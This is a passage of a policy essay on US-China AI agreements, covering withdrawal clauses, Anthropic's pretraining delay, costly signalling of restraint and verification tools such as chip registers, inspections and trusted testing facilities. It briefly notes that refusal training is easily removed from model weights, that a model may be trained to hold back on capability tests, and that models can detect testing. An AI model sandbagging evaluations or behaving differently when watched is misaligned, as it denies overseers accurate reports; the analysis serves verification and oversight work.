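Four months' notice offers less protection against another party to the agreement. A compute cap leaves existing data centres in place, so China or the United States could give notice and start a large training run on the day the notice period ended. Either country could prepare the data and plans beforehand without breaking the cap. Scher and colleagues propose monitoring large collections of chips, which would give more warning.

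Past treaties show that vague exit rules can fail, and so can generous ones. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 under a clause on extraordinary events, citing terrorists and rogue states. North Korea used a similar clause to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and other states still dispute whether that was legal. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 let countries leave with two years' notice and without giving a reason, and Japan did so. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if every country able to develop frontier AI had signed. But a government that expects AI to change quickly may refuse to sign an agreement it cannot leave.

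### Restraint by companies

In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" needed to slow automated AI development deliberately. Their statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has 1,386 signatories. They wanted governments and companies to be able to slow development if they needed more time, but did not ask for an immediate pause. They pointed out that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

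Amodei (2026) joined the call in September with *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that companies must improve their models more slowly. In November, Amodei set out principles for US legislation that include, besides the waiting period, risk assessments whenever a company begins training a frontier model or using it internally, mandatory outside testing, and independent evaluators with roughly the same access as employees. They would also let the government block internal training or use that posed an unacceptable risk to the public. A law like this would give the US government much of the authority it needs to make China any promise about unreleased models.

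*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported on the November essay on 30 November. The essay also announced two steps by Anthropic itself. The company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably the model behaves as intended. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage in which Amodei says that no incident prompted the delay and calls it very substantial in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

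As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research to improve future models. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the offer almost indescribably inadequate.

Forecasters have estimated how much time these measures would gain. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives figures from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence, so its results do not independently confirm those figures.

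| Measure | Estimated delay (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2 to 3 days until dangerous capabilities | Not among their headline results |
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research; 4 weeks until it can do nearly all white-collar work | 37 days |
| Longer wait for every new model | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months respectively, for a wait of 60 to 90 days | 126 days, for a wait of 60 days |

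Lifland's figures are medians, and those for the longer wait are highly uncertain. He thinks the estimate of 2 to 3 days is slightly too low. Even so, a 42-day delay that postpones dangerous capabilities by less than a week is a poor trade. Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods, with help from existing models, while the training run waits. The 14-day rule looks more effective because it would apply to every new model, but only if Anthropic kept it throughout the period of rapid progress. Under a 60-day rule, research would continue with the best model already in use, which Gould and Bostock say is only slightly behind the new one.

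The wording of the rule could reduce these gains. Lifland's estimate for the longer wait generously assumes that it begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Amodei's version covers only models with "significantly greater" capabilities, so a company might avoid the wait by making many modest improvements. Two governments that copied the rule would have to compare each new model with the last one that had completed its wait, so that modest improvements added up.

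Amodei and Lifland disagree about what such measures are for. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and he believes the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland thinks making them that small would take many years of slower development. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so the United States could not slow down for years without losing its lead. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then seek an international agreement. Domestic rules might be enough if Amodei is right about the risks, but if Lifland is right, they can only provide time for negotiations with Beijing.

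Anthropic's delay shows that a leading company is willing to postpone an important training run without a government order. The cost to the company is not yet clear, because the delay lasts until at least January. The delay is weak evidence about what a state would accept, because Anthropic chose the date, length and terms itself and can change them at any time, as it changed its scaling policy.

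Anthropic's restraint does not commit the United States to anything. The company's American competitors can continue training, and a government agency could use another company's model for work that Anthropic had postponed. Under international law, a private company's promise is not a promise by its government, but the Chinese government might still blame the U.S. government if Anthropic broke its word.

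A government must write a restraint into domestic rules before it can promise that restraint to another state. A president can order the armed forces to keep a person in charge of nuclear weapons, but the US government has no AI licensing law that would let it forbid a company to use its own model for research. China's main AI review does not cover internal models either. Until that changes, each government could promise only to seek such a law or to press its companies to comply with the restraint.

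### Rewriting a promise of human control

A promise about military use avoids this difficulty, because the state controls its own forces. But "humans will remain in control of military AI" is too vague to keep or break. The two accounts that Bessent gave of the Shenzhen understanding differed on whether it covered every military decision or only the launch of major operations. A more precise version could read:

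> From 1 January 2028 to 31 December 2032, neither country's armed forces or intelligence agencies will fire on, board or disable any vessel, aircraft, facility or computer network of the other country without a named official's approval of that specific action, if software proposed the action or chose its target. The official must first confirm the reason for the action from a source independent of the software. Automatic defences may fire without approval at missiles, aircraft or drones that are already attacking. Either country may withdraw early by giving four months' written notice and stating its reasons.

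| Element | Redrafted version | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Armed forces and intelligence agencies | The government can give them orders. Companies fall outside the promise unless they act for these bodies. |
| Act | Firing on, boarding or disabling something that belongs to the other country | Each is an event that the other side may be able to observe. Spying remains possible, which makes the promise easier to accept. |
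| Trigger | Software has proposed the action or chosen its target | "Software" avoids the dispute over "AI" and "SI". |
| Exception | Automatic defence against an attack in progress | A ship's crew may have only seconds to stop a missile. Without a written exception, each side would invent its own. |
| End date | 31 December 2032, or four months after notice | The parties must review the rule as weapons change. A state could not lawfully drop it in the first hours of a crisis. |

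Under the redraft, special forces could not have boarded the Chinese cargo ship until an official had found independent evidence for the chatbot's report that it was carrying nuclear parts. The aircraft could still have taken off, so the rule would not have prevented the whole scare.

A commander who sends out several hundred drones cannot realistically approve each shot. Negotiators might let one approval cover a type of target within a small area for an hour, but every such allowance leaves more of the decision to the machine. Independent confirmation will also become harder to find as armed forces use AI to process satellite images and intercepted messages. Two programs may appear to agree because both used the same mistaken report, so the official would need to trace the evidence to its source.

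The redraft applies to any software, whether or not it is publicly known, so the United States could accept the redraft without telling China about any unreleased models.

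## Making a promise of restraint believable

The redrafted promise of human control clearly defines a breach, but Beijing would still have to decide whether Washington meant to keep it. This judgment is harder when the promise concerns an unreleased model, because Beijing may not know what the model can do or even that it exists. A government can make its promise more believable by accepting a burden that would deter a dishonest government, or by giving up the means to break its word. The steps Washington could take soon would probably reassure Beijing only a little, and fuller guarantees would require technology that nobody has built.

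### Why private assurances carry little weight

Suppose Washington confidentially tells Beijing that an American model can disable power grids, and promises never to use it that way. A government that meant to keep the promise would say this, but so would one that was planning an attack and wanted Beijing to stay calm. Beijing can't tell the two apart from the promise alone, which is why political scientists call such promises "cheap talk". Secrecy weakens the promise further. Voters and allies can't punish Washington for breaking a promise they never heard, and Beijing can't monitor a model it has no access to.

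Yoder (2026) argues in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* that reassuring a rival is generally harder than convincing it of a willingness to fight. A state that intends to fight loses nothing by publicly staking its reputation on a threat, because it will carry the threat out. But a state that wants peace often has to weaken itself to prove it. If the United States gave up some military uses of AI to reassure China, for instance, it would also have fewer options against Russia. Honest states hesitate to make such sacrifices, and dishonest states can easily copy gestures that require less sacrifice.

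AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* goes further, arguing that states cannot trust a rival's assurances about superintelligence at all. Patell and Guest reply that states could build that trust deliberately. The restraint they have in mind is narrower than most of the commitments in the previous section. The United States could keep developing stronger models but would have to convince its rivals that it would never use them to end another country's independence.

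### A signal with numbers

Suppose a state can adopt a limit that closes every military programme for using unreleased models to attack foreign power grids. A restrained state had little use for such a programme, so it loses 2 by adopting the limit. An aggressive state was counting on the programme, so it loses 10. Either state gains 5 if it is believed, because its rival then stops preparing for a conflict.

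| State | Cost of the limit | Value of being believed | Net gain | Adopts the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrained | 2 | 5 | 3 | Yes |
| Aggressive | 10 | 5 | −5 | No |
| Aggressive, with a secret site | 4 | 5 | 1 | Yes |
| Aggressive, offered a larger reward | 10 | 12 | 2 | Yes |

In the first two rows, only the restrained state adopts the limit, so a rival can safely infer that any state that adopts it is restrained. The signal works because an aggressive state would lose more from the limit than it would gain from being believed.

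The aggressive state's loss from the limit might fall to 4 if it could move most of the programme to a secret site. Both kinds of state would then adopt the limit, so a rival that had put the chance of aggression at 40% would have no reason to change its estimate. If the rival stopped rewarding states for adopting the limit, even the restrained state would have no reason to adopt it, because it would lose 2 and gain nothing.

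A rival can also make the signal unreliable by rewarding it too generously. If the reward for being believed rises to 12, the aggressive state gains by adopting the limit even when it bears the full loss of 10. *Trust, Cooperation, and the Tradeoffs of Reciprocity* describes the general problem that the more readily a state rewards cooperation, the more reason hostile states have to fake it.

Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, found that reassurance is possible when trustworthy states will take greater risks for cooperation than untrustworthy ones. Laboratory experiments in *Signaling under the Security Dilemma* strongly supported the direction of the effects that Kydd's model predicts, but this does not establish that reassuring signals usually bring about cooperation.

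### Four kinds of costly signal

A state can bear the cost of a signal immediately or later, and that cost may or may not depend on whether the state keeps its word. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) combines these two distinctions to identify four kinds of signal, which Patell and Guest apply to AI.

A state ties its hands by arranging to be penalized if it breaks its promise. A president could publicly vow to use powerful AI only in ways that respect other countries' sovereignty, and would lose face by breaking the vow. But American voters might not mind a broken promise to a rival if the United States gained from it. Yoder cites experiments in which the public punished broken assurances less than broken threats, or not at all, while Patell and Guest cite one that found public punishment can make assurances credible. Foreign governments could punish the United States in later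 dealings, but only if it still needed their cooperation.

A sunk cost is one that a state incurs immediately and cannot recover, whatever it does next. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of large-scale investment in AI testing facilities. Anthropic's six-week training delay was also a sunk cost, though a company incurred it rather than a state. The delay illustrates another difficulty that Yoder identifies, that a rival may not know what motivated a signal. Anthropic delayed training to improve security and alignment, so Beijing can infer little from it about how Washington would treat China.

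Installment costs come due in the future whether or not the state keeps its promise. CSET gives the example of a government tracking the use of AI chips in data centres with tools it would have to keep running year after year. A rival may discount these costs because the government could stop paying them.

With reducible costs, the state pays first and can recover some or all of the money later. A country that builds bomb shelters to back a threat recovers part of the expense if war comes, because fewer of its people die. For a promise of restraint, the state should instead recover its money by keeping the peace. CSET suggests investing in AI models whose workings people can understand, which costs money at first but may pay off over time. A deposit that the state forfeits if it breaks its promise would create a more direct incentive.

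Quek tested the four kinds on 1,707 American adults in 2017. Participants read about a country that had threatened war over a territory, then rated from 0 to 6 how likely it was to carry out the threat.

| Signal | When the state pays | AI example | Average rating at no, low and high cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks its promise | A public vow to respect sovereignty | 4.45, 4.18, 4.91 |
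| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does | A large testing facility | 3.42, 2.99, 4.27 |
| Installment cost | Later, whatever it does | Yearly accounts of AI chips | 4.00, 3.85, 4.35 |
| Reducible cost | Now, with a refund if it keeps its promise | AI chips held abroad as a deposit | 3.11, 4.04, 4.95 |

Reducible costs were the only kind that raised credibility even when they were low. But their baseline rating was the lowest, and at low cost they still scored below the free signal from the tying-hands experiment. Participants were also judging threats between invented countries, so the results are only weak evidence about a promise of restraint between Washington and Beijing.

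### Why overwhelming power weakens these signals

Patell and Guest model the risk of preventive war as a game. The United States sends a signal of restraint, China decides whether to attack, and if China holds back, the United States gains a decisive advantage from AI and decides whether to exploit it.

Suppose that war would cost each side 10 and that an aggressive United States would gain 50 from dominating China. A restrained United States would pay a sunk cost of up to 10 to avoid the war. An aggressive one would pay up to 60, because it would avoid the war and also gain the 50. China therefore learns nothing from seeing the United States pay, since an aggressive government would pay any amount a restrained one would. Installment costs fail for the same reason.

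Tying hands and reducible costs can work because the penalty depends on what the United States does with its advantage. If the penalty for domination is at least 50, even an aggressive government has nothing to gain by breaking its promise, so China doesn't need to know which kind of government it faces. China could tell only in the unusual case where an aggressive government would rather fight immediately than hold an unused advantage while China caught up. In that case, the penalty would have to be at least 60.

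It is hard to make the penalty for breaking the promise large enough. Patell and Guest doubt that damage to a country's reputation could outweigh the gains from domination. Financial penalties may also be too small, because a sum that seems huge today could be trivial to a country that AI has made far richer.

### Giving up the means to break a promise

A state could instead make a breach impossible through what Patell and Guest call a "foreclosure guarantee". It might ensure that its AI systems cannot design overwhelming weapons, or that they refuse to do so even on government orders. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* suggests that rivals would much prefer a guarantee that they won't be dominated, combined with a share of the wealth from superintelligence, to risking nuclear war. But it concludes that trust achieves little without credible commitments.

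Nobody yet knows how to provide such a guarantee. Users regularly get AI models to do things that their developers tried to prevent, and anyone with a model's weights can cheaply remove its tendency to refuse. The United States would therefore have to show that a model was safe and that nobody had altered it since. It would also have to show that it had no other highly capable models that China didn't know about, because a single unreleased model could make a guarantee about all the known ones worthless.

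Even a model that refused all weapons work might make scientific discoveries that people could turn into weapons, so a strict guarantee might have to restrict useful research too. The model might also help build a successor without the same limits. Patell and Guest consider requiring each model to refuse to help build a successor unless it carries the same guarantee. They warn that this would make AI systems harder to correct, and that someone could use the same method to lock in malicious principles.

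Even a perfect guarantee might not satisfy China. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, distinguish a promise not to threaten a rival's sovereignty from a promise not to get too far ahead of it. The leading state would prefer the first, which would let it keep most of its lead. The lagging state may prefer the second and want to demand it early, because it would have far less bargaining power once the leader was developing weapons that nobody had foreseen.

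### What Washington could do now

Patell and Guest also propose measures, most of which need no technical breakthrough. They expect each to be inadequate alone but think several together might reassure a rival.

Regular diplomatic talks give Beijing repeated evidence of American aims and let Washington find out whether Beijing believes its assurances. Officials could also point to benefits both countries would share, such as new treatments for disease. These discussions could take place in the AI dialogue agreed in September 2026, although its published agenda does not include them.

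A **model specification** sets out how a developer wants its model to behave. Developers could add respect for other countries' sovereignty, a principle the United States has already endorsed in the UN Charter and the Shanghai Communiqué with China. This would signal restraint even if officials could get around the specification. But a published specification may not apply to every version of a model, such as the version of Mythos without safeguards.

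**Rules for internal use.** The government could limit access to model versions that lack the sovereignty principle, and require monitoring and audits whenever someone removes the principle. It could also adopt a public process for changing the specification. These rules would create small obstacles for an official who wanted to misuse a model, and breaking them would make a scandal more likely.

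**Hardware limits.** Special processors attached to AI chips could block certain kinds of computation. Their designers say the technology might take several years to develop. The earlier problem would also apply, since a model without obviously dangerous abilities can still contribute to weapons research.

**Staffing.** A president could appoint military and political leaders with long records of respecting other countries' sovereignty. Such records may be hard to judge from abroad, and the officials might behave differently once they had much more power.

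The Pentagon uses special access programs to protect its most sensitive weapons and technologies. For some programs, the defense secretary can issue a waiver that restricts information to a few members of Congress and their staff. Patell and Guest would end these waivers for weapons developed with AI. The Pentagon could also declare that it would use such weapons only in response to aggression, and its policy chief could take part in talks with rivals.

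**War powers.** Congress could require the president to consult it before using force against another state. The requirement would need careful wording. A 2014 bill covered combat operations involving members of the armed forces that lasted, or that the president expected to last, more than a week, so similar wording might not cover an AI-enabled cyberattack that crippled a country in an hour. Congress could also tighten the rules on covert action, which let a president delay telling the intelligence committees as long as the notice is eventually "timely", by setting a fixed deadline that would be harder to evade.

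### Speculative mechanisms

Patell and Guest describe three stronger mechanisms, which they call speculative. They think the United States is very unlikely to accept these mechanisms today, and they find it far from obvious that it should.

The first is escrow, in which a third party holds American assets and keeps them if the United States breaks its promise. If the assets came back on a fixed date, an aggressive government could wait until then to attack. The United States might instead keep many AI chips permanently in another country and use them remotely, so that the host could seize or destroy them after a breach. But the deposit would have to be worth more to the United States than domination, and a sufficiently powerful United States might take it back by force.

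"Active shields" are weapons that can fire only after an enemy attacks. They would reassure China only if they made up a large part of the American arsenal and China was confident that the United States had no secret weapons without the restriction. Each weapon would also have to detect which side started a conflict, and both sides would have reason to feed it false information. A weapon that stops working inside certain borders would be simpler because it only has to detect its own location.

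Automatic degradation would punish the United States for striking first, for example by cutting power to important military data centres. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had a loosely similar rule: UN sanctions would return after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A false alarm would be much more dangerous with automatic degradation, because if an enemy forged evidence of an American attack, the system might disable American defences just when the country needed them.

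### Later governments, changed aims and hidden limits

A president can make a sincere promise that a successor abandons, much as President Trump revoked his predecessor's reporting rule for large training runs. In the model by Patell and Guest, China holds back only if

**p ≤ c / V**

where p is the chance that a restrained American government becomes aggressive before it gains the advantage, c is what war would cost China, and V is what China would lose by being dominated. If c is 10 and V is 100, China will tolerate a chance of no more than 10%. Beijing could easily expect a greater risk from a single presidential election.

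Continuing diplomacy can renew a promise under each new government. Patell and Guest add that restraint need not last forever, because China may expect to catch up or gain some other advantage. Aarne and Petrie propose AI chips that accept new rules only when all or most participating states have approved them with digital signatures, so a new president could not rewrite the rules alone. A country able to make its own chips could still leave by building new ones without the restriction, but this would take time and give others a chance to react.

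Power may also change what a government wants. Yoder gives the example of China in the early 2000s, when it largely cooperated with US-led institutions. American observers couldn't tell whether China supported them or was waiting until it was stronger. Chinese observers would have the same trouble interpreting American restraint on AI. Patell and Guest argue that a dominant United States would still have some reason to protect its reputation, since it might do better by leading a prosperous world than by ruling as a tyrant. They concede that this is probably not enough by itself.

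The problem would be smaller if AI progress gave neither country a sudden advantage. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small and uneven steps, which would give each side time to see how the other used its growing power. But secrecy can make gradual progress look sudden from outside, as it did with Mythos. Mazarr also proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. He thinks there is too little trust to rely on promises alone, so his main proposal is to make each country's infrastructure and AI industry harder to cripple.

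Another weakness of several of the practical measures is that Beijing may not be able to see them. If the Pentagon ended its waivers, more members of Congress would learn about secret AI weapons, but China would not. An internal audit might stop an American official from misusing a model but reassure no one abroad. Patell and Guest acknowledge this problem for staffing and suggest combining appointments with public statements and diplomacy. Publishing more about the other measures would also help, but CSET notes that transparency can conflict with security. Visible domestic changes do sometimes reassure a rival. Western governments came to trust Mikhail Gorbachev more after he freed dissidents and relaxed limits on emigration.

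Patell and Guest's most persuasive reply is that Beijing only has to be confident enough in American restraint not to attack, rather than certain of it. Suppose China would attack if it put the risk of domination above 10%. It sees a 40% chance that the United States will gain a decisive advantage, and a 30% chance that the United States would then abuse that advantage, for a total risk of 12%. If restraint measures lowered China's estimate of the chance of abuse to 20%, the total risk would fall to 8% and China would not attack. But if a capability disclosure then raised its estimate of the chance of a decisive advantage to 60%, the total risk would return to 12%. A government that plans to reveal a very powerful model should therefore have its restraint measures in place first.

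## Checking reports and promises

Governments can check some of a rival's claims more easily than others. The victim of an AI accident can immediately compare an incident notification with its own network logs. Outside testers could confirm a report about a known model, but they would need secure facilities that both sides trust, and none exist yet. Very large training runs are hard to hide, at least for now. No available method can show that a rival has no secret model, which weakens every promise about unreleased capabilities.

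### True, complete and kept

If Beijing receives the notice about the grid model, it will want to know whether the model can do what Washington describes and whether American companies have similar models that Washington left out. If Washington has also promised a limit, Beijing will need to know whether Washington is keeping it. An accurate notice could describe only the least dangerous of five models, and a state could report every model it has while breaking a promise about how it uses them.

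*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, divides the problem in a similar way. AI companies and cloud providers would confidentially declare their large clusters of chips and what they use them for. A checker would then have to establish that the chips did the declared work, that this work obeyed the rules, that the declared chips did no other large job, and that nobody has a large undeclared cluster. A cheat has to get past only one of these checks, so the system is about as strong as the weakest one. The paper covers work that occupies thousands of advanced chips for months, and most of its methods would miss smaller jobs.

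| Tool | What it helps to establish | Maturity | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic hash | That nobody has changed a report since a given date | Ready | A false report has a hash too |
| Satellite images and power data | Whether a list of large sites is true and complete | In use | Small or disguised sites |
| Chip register | Whether a list of chips is complete | Feasible for new chips | Chips already sold or smuggled |
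| On-site inspection | Whether declared sites match their description, and whether limits hold there | Usable now, given access | States may close military sites |
| Records of chip use | Whether declared work is true and complete, and whether a training limit holds | Partly developed | Small errors can hide large runs |
| Hardware-enabled guarantees | The same, with less human access | Years of work remain | Skilled attackers may break them |
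| Tests in a trusted facility | Whether a capability report is true | Small pilots only | The owner may supply the wrong model |
| Interviews and protected reporting | All three questions | Usable now | A small, loyal group can keep a secret |

### Declarations that nobody checks

The Biological Weapons Convention is a case of reporting without verification. It has banned the development and stockpiling of biological weapons since 1975, but it has no inspectors. Since 1987 its members have exchanged yearly declarations as a confidence-building measure. These now cover high-security laboratories, research on defence against biological weapons, and unusual outbreaks of disease. In most years, fewer than half of the members have sent one.

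The Soviet Union submitted declarations from the start but left out its large secret weapons programme. Russia acknowledged the programme on the official form only in 1992. Western governments had learned far more about it from Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist in the programme who defected to Britain in 1989. The members later negotiated a protocol to add inspections, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. It argued that the inspections would not catch cheats and would put defence and business secrets at risk.

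Scher and colleagues propose yearly declarations on AI systems for an early stage of cooperation, and these would start from the same position. They could still be useful, because they would let an honest state calm some suspicions and would require a dishonest one to put a specific lie on record. But the Chinese government would be unwise to infer from a short American list that the United States had few dangerous models.

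### Fixing what a report says

A state can at least prove that it did not rewrite a report later. Suppose Washington records the grid finding in February but isn't ready to share it. Officials add a long random number to the report and run the file through a hash function, a public mathematical procedure that turns a file of any length into a short code. The widely used SHA-256 produces a 64-character code. The same file always gives the same code, and changing a comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from the code or to find a second file that matches it.

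Washington sends Beijing only the 64 characters. When Washington hands over the report and the random number in April, Beijing runs them through the same function. If the codes match, Beijing knows that the text is the one Washington had in February. A report built from standard phrases and ranges has a limited number of possible versions, so without the random number Beijing could guess the text by hashing every version until one matched.

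A false report can be hashed as easily as a true one, so the match doesn't show whether the model can disable a grid. A dishonest sender could also send the hashes of two contradictory reports and later reveal whichever suited it. The two sides could prevent this by numbering every hash and requiring the sender to reveal the report behind each one by a fixed date. If a company also records the hash of a model's weights, testers can confirm months later that they have received the same file. They can't confirm from the hash that the company's staff use that model.

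### Finding the chips

Satellites can photograph a data centre without anyone's permission. The main clue in the images is cooling equipment, as it was at Horinger. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes how this equipment becomes less distinctive at smaller sites. A site with the capacity of 10,000 H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs rows of cooling towers or large chiller plants, which few ordinary buildings of its size (about 2,000 square metres) have. At 1,000 chips, the coolers look like those on a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre shipping container.

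Koopmanschap and Barten rely on one open study, in which image-classifying software found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better. But these figures hold only if the owner isn't hiding anything, and Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out a disguised site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although a site near the upper end would be difficult to conceal.

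Power records add some evidence because data centres use electricity at a steady rate day and night. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines do too, and US officials have identified 137 of these mines in their country alone. A foreign checker would also need the electricity company's cooperation.

A chip register tracks each chip from manufacture to destruction. The factory gives the chip an identity number, every later owner reports where it goes, and inspectors check random samples. New chips are fairly easy to track because so few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures almost all of the most advanced processors, three companies supply the fast memory, and only ASML of the Netherlands makes the most advanced lithography machines. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider tracking chips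 more reliable than searching for secret data centres, partly because developers may learn to train one model across many sites.

Chips that companies have already bought are harder to register. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owning company. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace much of the rest, but that would still leave about a million unaccounted for. Smuggled chips may have no paper trail, and Barnett warns that a state expecting a ban might stockpile chips beforehand.

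Enforcing export controls could show which verification methods work before two rivals have to depend on them. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes requiring buyers to return randomly chosen chips at short notice, which a company that had passed its chips to someone else would struggle to do. It also proposes comparing a buyer's declared use of the chips with its line of business. These checks detect violations but don't prevent them.

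Inspections can provide information that a register can't. Inspectors visit a declared data centre, count the chips, compare their identity numbers and install tamper-evident cameras. They can also compare the building with its plans to look for hidden rooms, as nuclear inspectors do. Scher and Thiergart think these visits could start immediately if governments allowed access. The agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues would allow groups of chips more powerful than 16 H100s only in monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would apply to far more than the leading companies.

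Access is most doubtful at military sites. The START treaties are an encouraging precedent, since Washington and Moscow accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds other parallels with nuclear safeguards, such as between chip registers and inspectors' accounts of nuclear material, but cautions that the analogy has important limits. One obvious difference is that models, unlike plutonium, can be copied, and copying one doesn't require moving any chips.

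### Finding out what the chips did

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they can ask the owner how the chips were used. The owner keeps a record of every large job, including the code, the data and regular snapshots of the model during training. Inspectors pick a random stretch of the record, rerun the training from one snapshot and check whether the result is close to the next snapshot. If the declared jobs are genuine and together fill nearly all the available chip-hours, the owner had too few chip-hours left for a large secret run.

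A clever owner might create fake snapshots that pass this test, or claim that an ordinary job took much longer than it did. Baker and colleagues would use power meters to look for declared jobs that run suspiciously slowly or chips that draw more electricity than the jobs need. They would also consider devices that copy a sample of the data passing between chips. The most thorough version of these devices requires new hardware next to the chips, and precise monitoring might require one device per chip, or millions in total.

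A simpler measure is to make forbidden training impractical. Chips that train a large model together constantly exchange huge amounts of data, while a model that answers questions sends out only text. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre's chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Inspectors would have to check the cables but would not need to see any code.

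*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that all these methods depend on how much of the world's chip stock the monitoring covers and assume a known owner who cooperates.

Hardware-enabled guarantees would automate part of the inspectors' work, and the leading state might also use them to signal restraint. A small security processor sits beside the AI chip in a sealed enclosure. It takes snapshots of the chip's memory, compares them with the declared job and signs a statement of the result. A foreign government can verify this statement without seeing the model. A stricter design would block forbidden work, or destroy the chip if someone opened the enclosure. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips.

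Their security against a determined state is much less certain. Researchers working alone on small budgets have broken the protections of leading hardware companies. Baker and colleagues think separate devices would avoid the worst of these problems, since engineers can design them for security and add them to existing chips. Features inside the AI chip could eventually give more precise results, but a flaw there might be impossible to repair, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

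Each government would also fear that the other had hidden a weakness in the design. Aarne and Petrie suggest fitting two security processors, one from each bloc, and locking the device if their outputs disagree. During production, inspectors could pull out one finished device in a thousand and examine it closely. If a saboteur slipped in 1,000 altered devices, the chance of picking at least one would be

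**1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%**

For ten altered devices, the chance of escaping detection falls to about 1%. Sampling is therefore a reasonable defence against a secret training run, which needs many compromised chips, but a poor one against model theft, which may need only one compromised device.

### Testing a model without handing it over

None of this would tell Beijing whether the grid notice was true. For that, someone has to run the model, and Washington won't send Beijing the weights. Baker and colleagues describe a facility that both sides could trust because each controls what it is most afraid of. For the grid model, it might work like this:

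1. China supplies and operates the computers inside an inner room, so it knows that nobody has rigged them.
2. The United States guards the building, blocks radio signals and searches everyone who leaves, so it knows that nobody has taken the weights.
3. The American company loads the model, and Chinese testers run it against a simulated power grid.
4. Only an agreed result leaves the room, such as "succeeded in at least one attempt in ten".

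Confidential computing, a security feature of some recent chips, is meant to do the same without a special building. Both parties encrypt their data, inspect the test program in advance and receive only its output. Britain's AI Security Institute has used such features in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit group that develops privacy tools. Baker and colleagues expect that attackers could break current versions.

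It is harder to know that the company has supplied the right model. Testers can compare its hash with an earlier one, but they also need records from the company's own computers to show that staff use the same file. Testers can expose an exaggerated claim fairly easily, since the model will fail the test, but an understated claim is much harder to expose because a failure may only mean that they didn't find the right approach or that the company trained the model to hold back. Results are also harder to interpret when a model can pick up signs that it is being tested, which is part of the wider decline in oversight that AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes.

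### Asking the people who would know

A large secret project needs many people to keep quiet. The published credits list 287 contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, and probably omit many of the people who built and maintained the data centres. Baker and colleagues propose letting employees see, in confidence, some of what their employer has declared, and having them meet inspectors regularly in person. Staff could then report a false statement without having to seek anyone out, and rewards and anonymity would encourage them to do so. Inspectors could also interview employees using an agreed list of questions and look for inconsistencies.

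These methods need no new technology and bear on all three questions. They also make the technical checks harder to defeat, since someone has to tamper with the meters or forge the records, and that person could reveal it. However, their reliability is unclear because a government could confine a violation to a few chosen people and watch them closely, and it will need fewer people as AI takes over more research. Existing law also doesn't give whistleblowers the protection they would need. California's whistleblower rules, for example, cover reports to American authorities but not to Chinese inspectors.

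Intelligence agencies can seek out insiders and intercept messages without the other side's consent. The International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of nuclear violations from national intelligence agencies rather than from its own inspectors. But an agency may be unable to share its evidence, which makes its accusations hard for third countries to judge.

### A compute limit in numbers

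Suppose the two governments ban training runs above 10²⁶ operations. Assume that one chip delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, which is roughly what an H100 manages in practice. A run at the limit needs

**10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds**

This is about 2.9 million chip-days, or some 29,000 chips running for 100 days. They would draw around 29 megawatts, enough for satellite images to reveal the site unless the owner had disguised it.

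Lower caps on training compute are much harder to check. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, four of which set a cap, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations.

| Ceiling (operations) | Chips needed for 100 days | Approximate power | Would satellite images reveal the site? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ | 290,000 | 290 MW | Yes, and it would be very hard to disguise |
| 10²⁶ | 29,000 | 29 MW | Yes, unless the owner disguised it |
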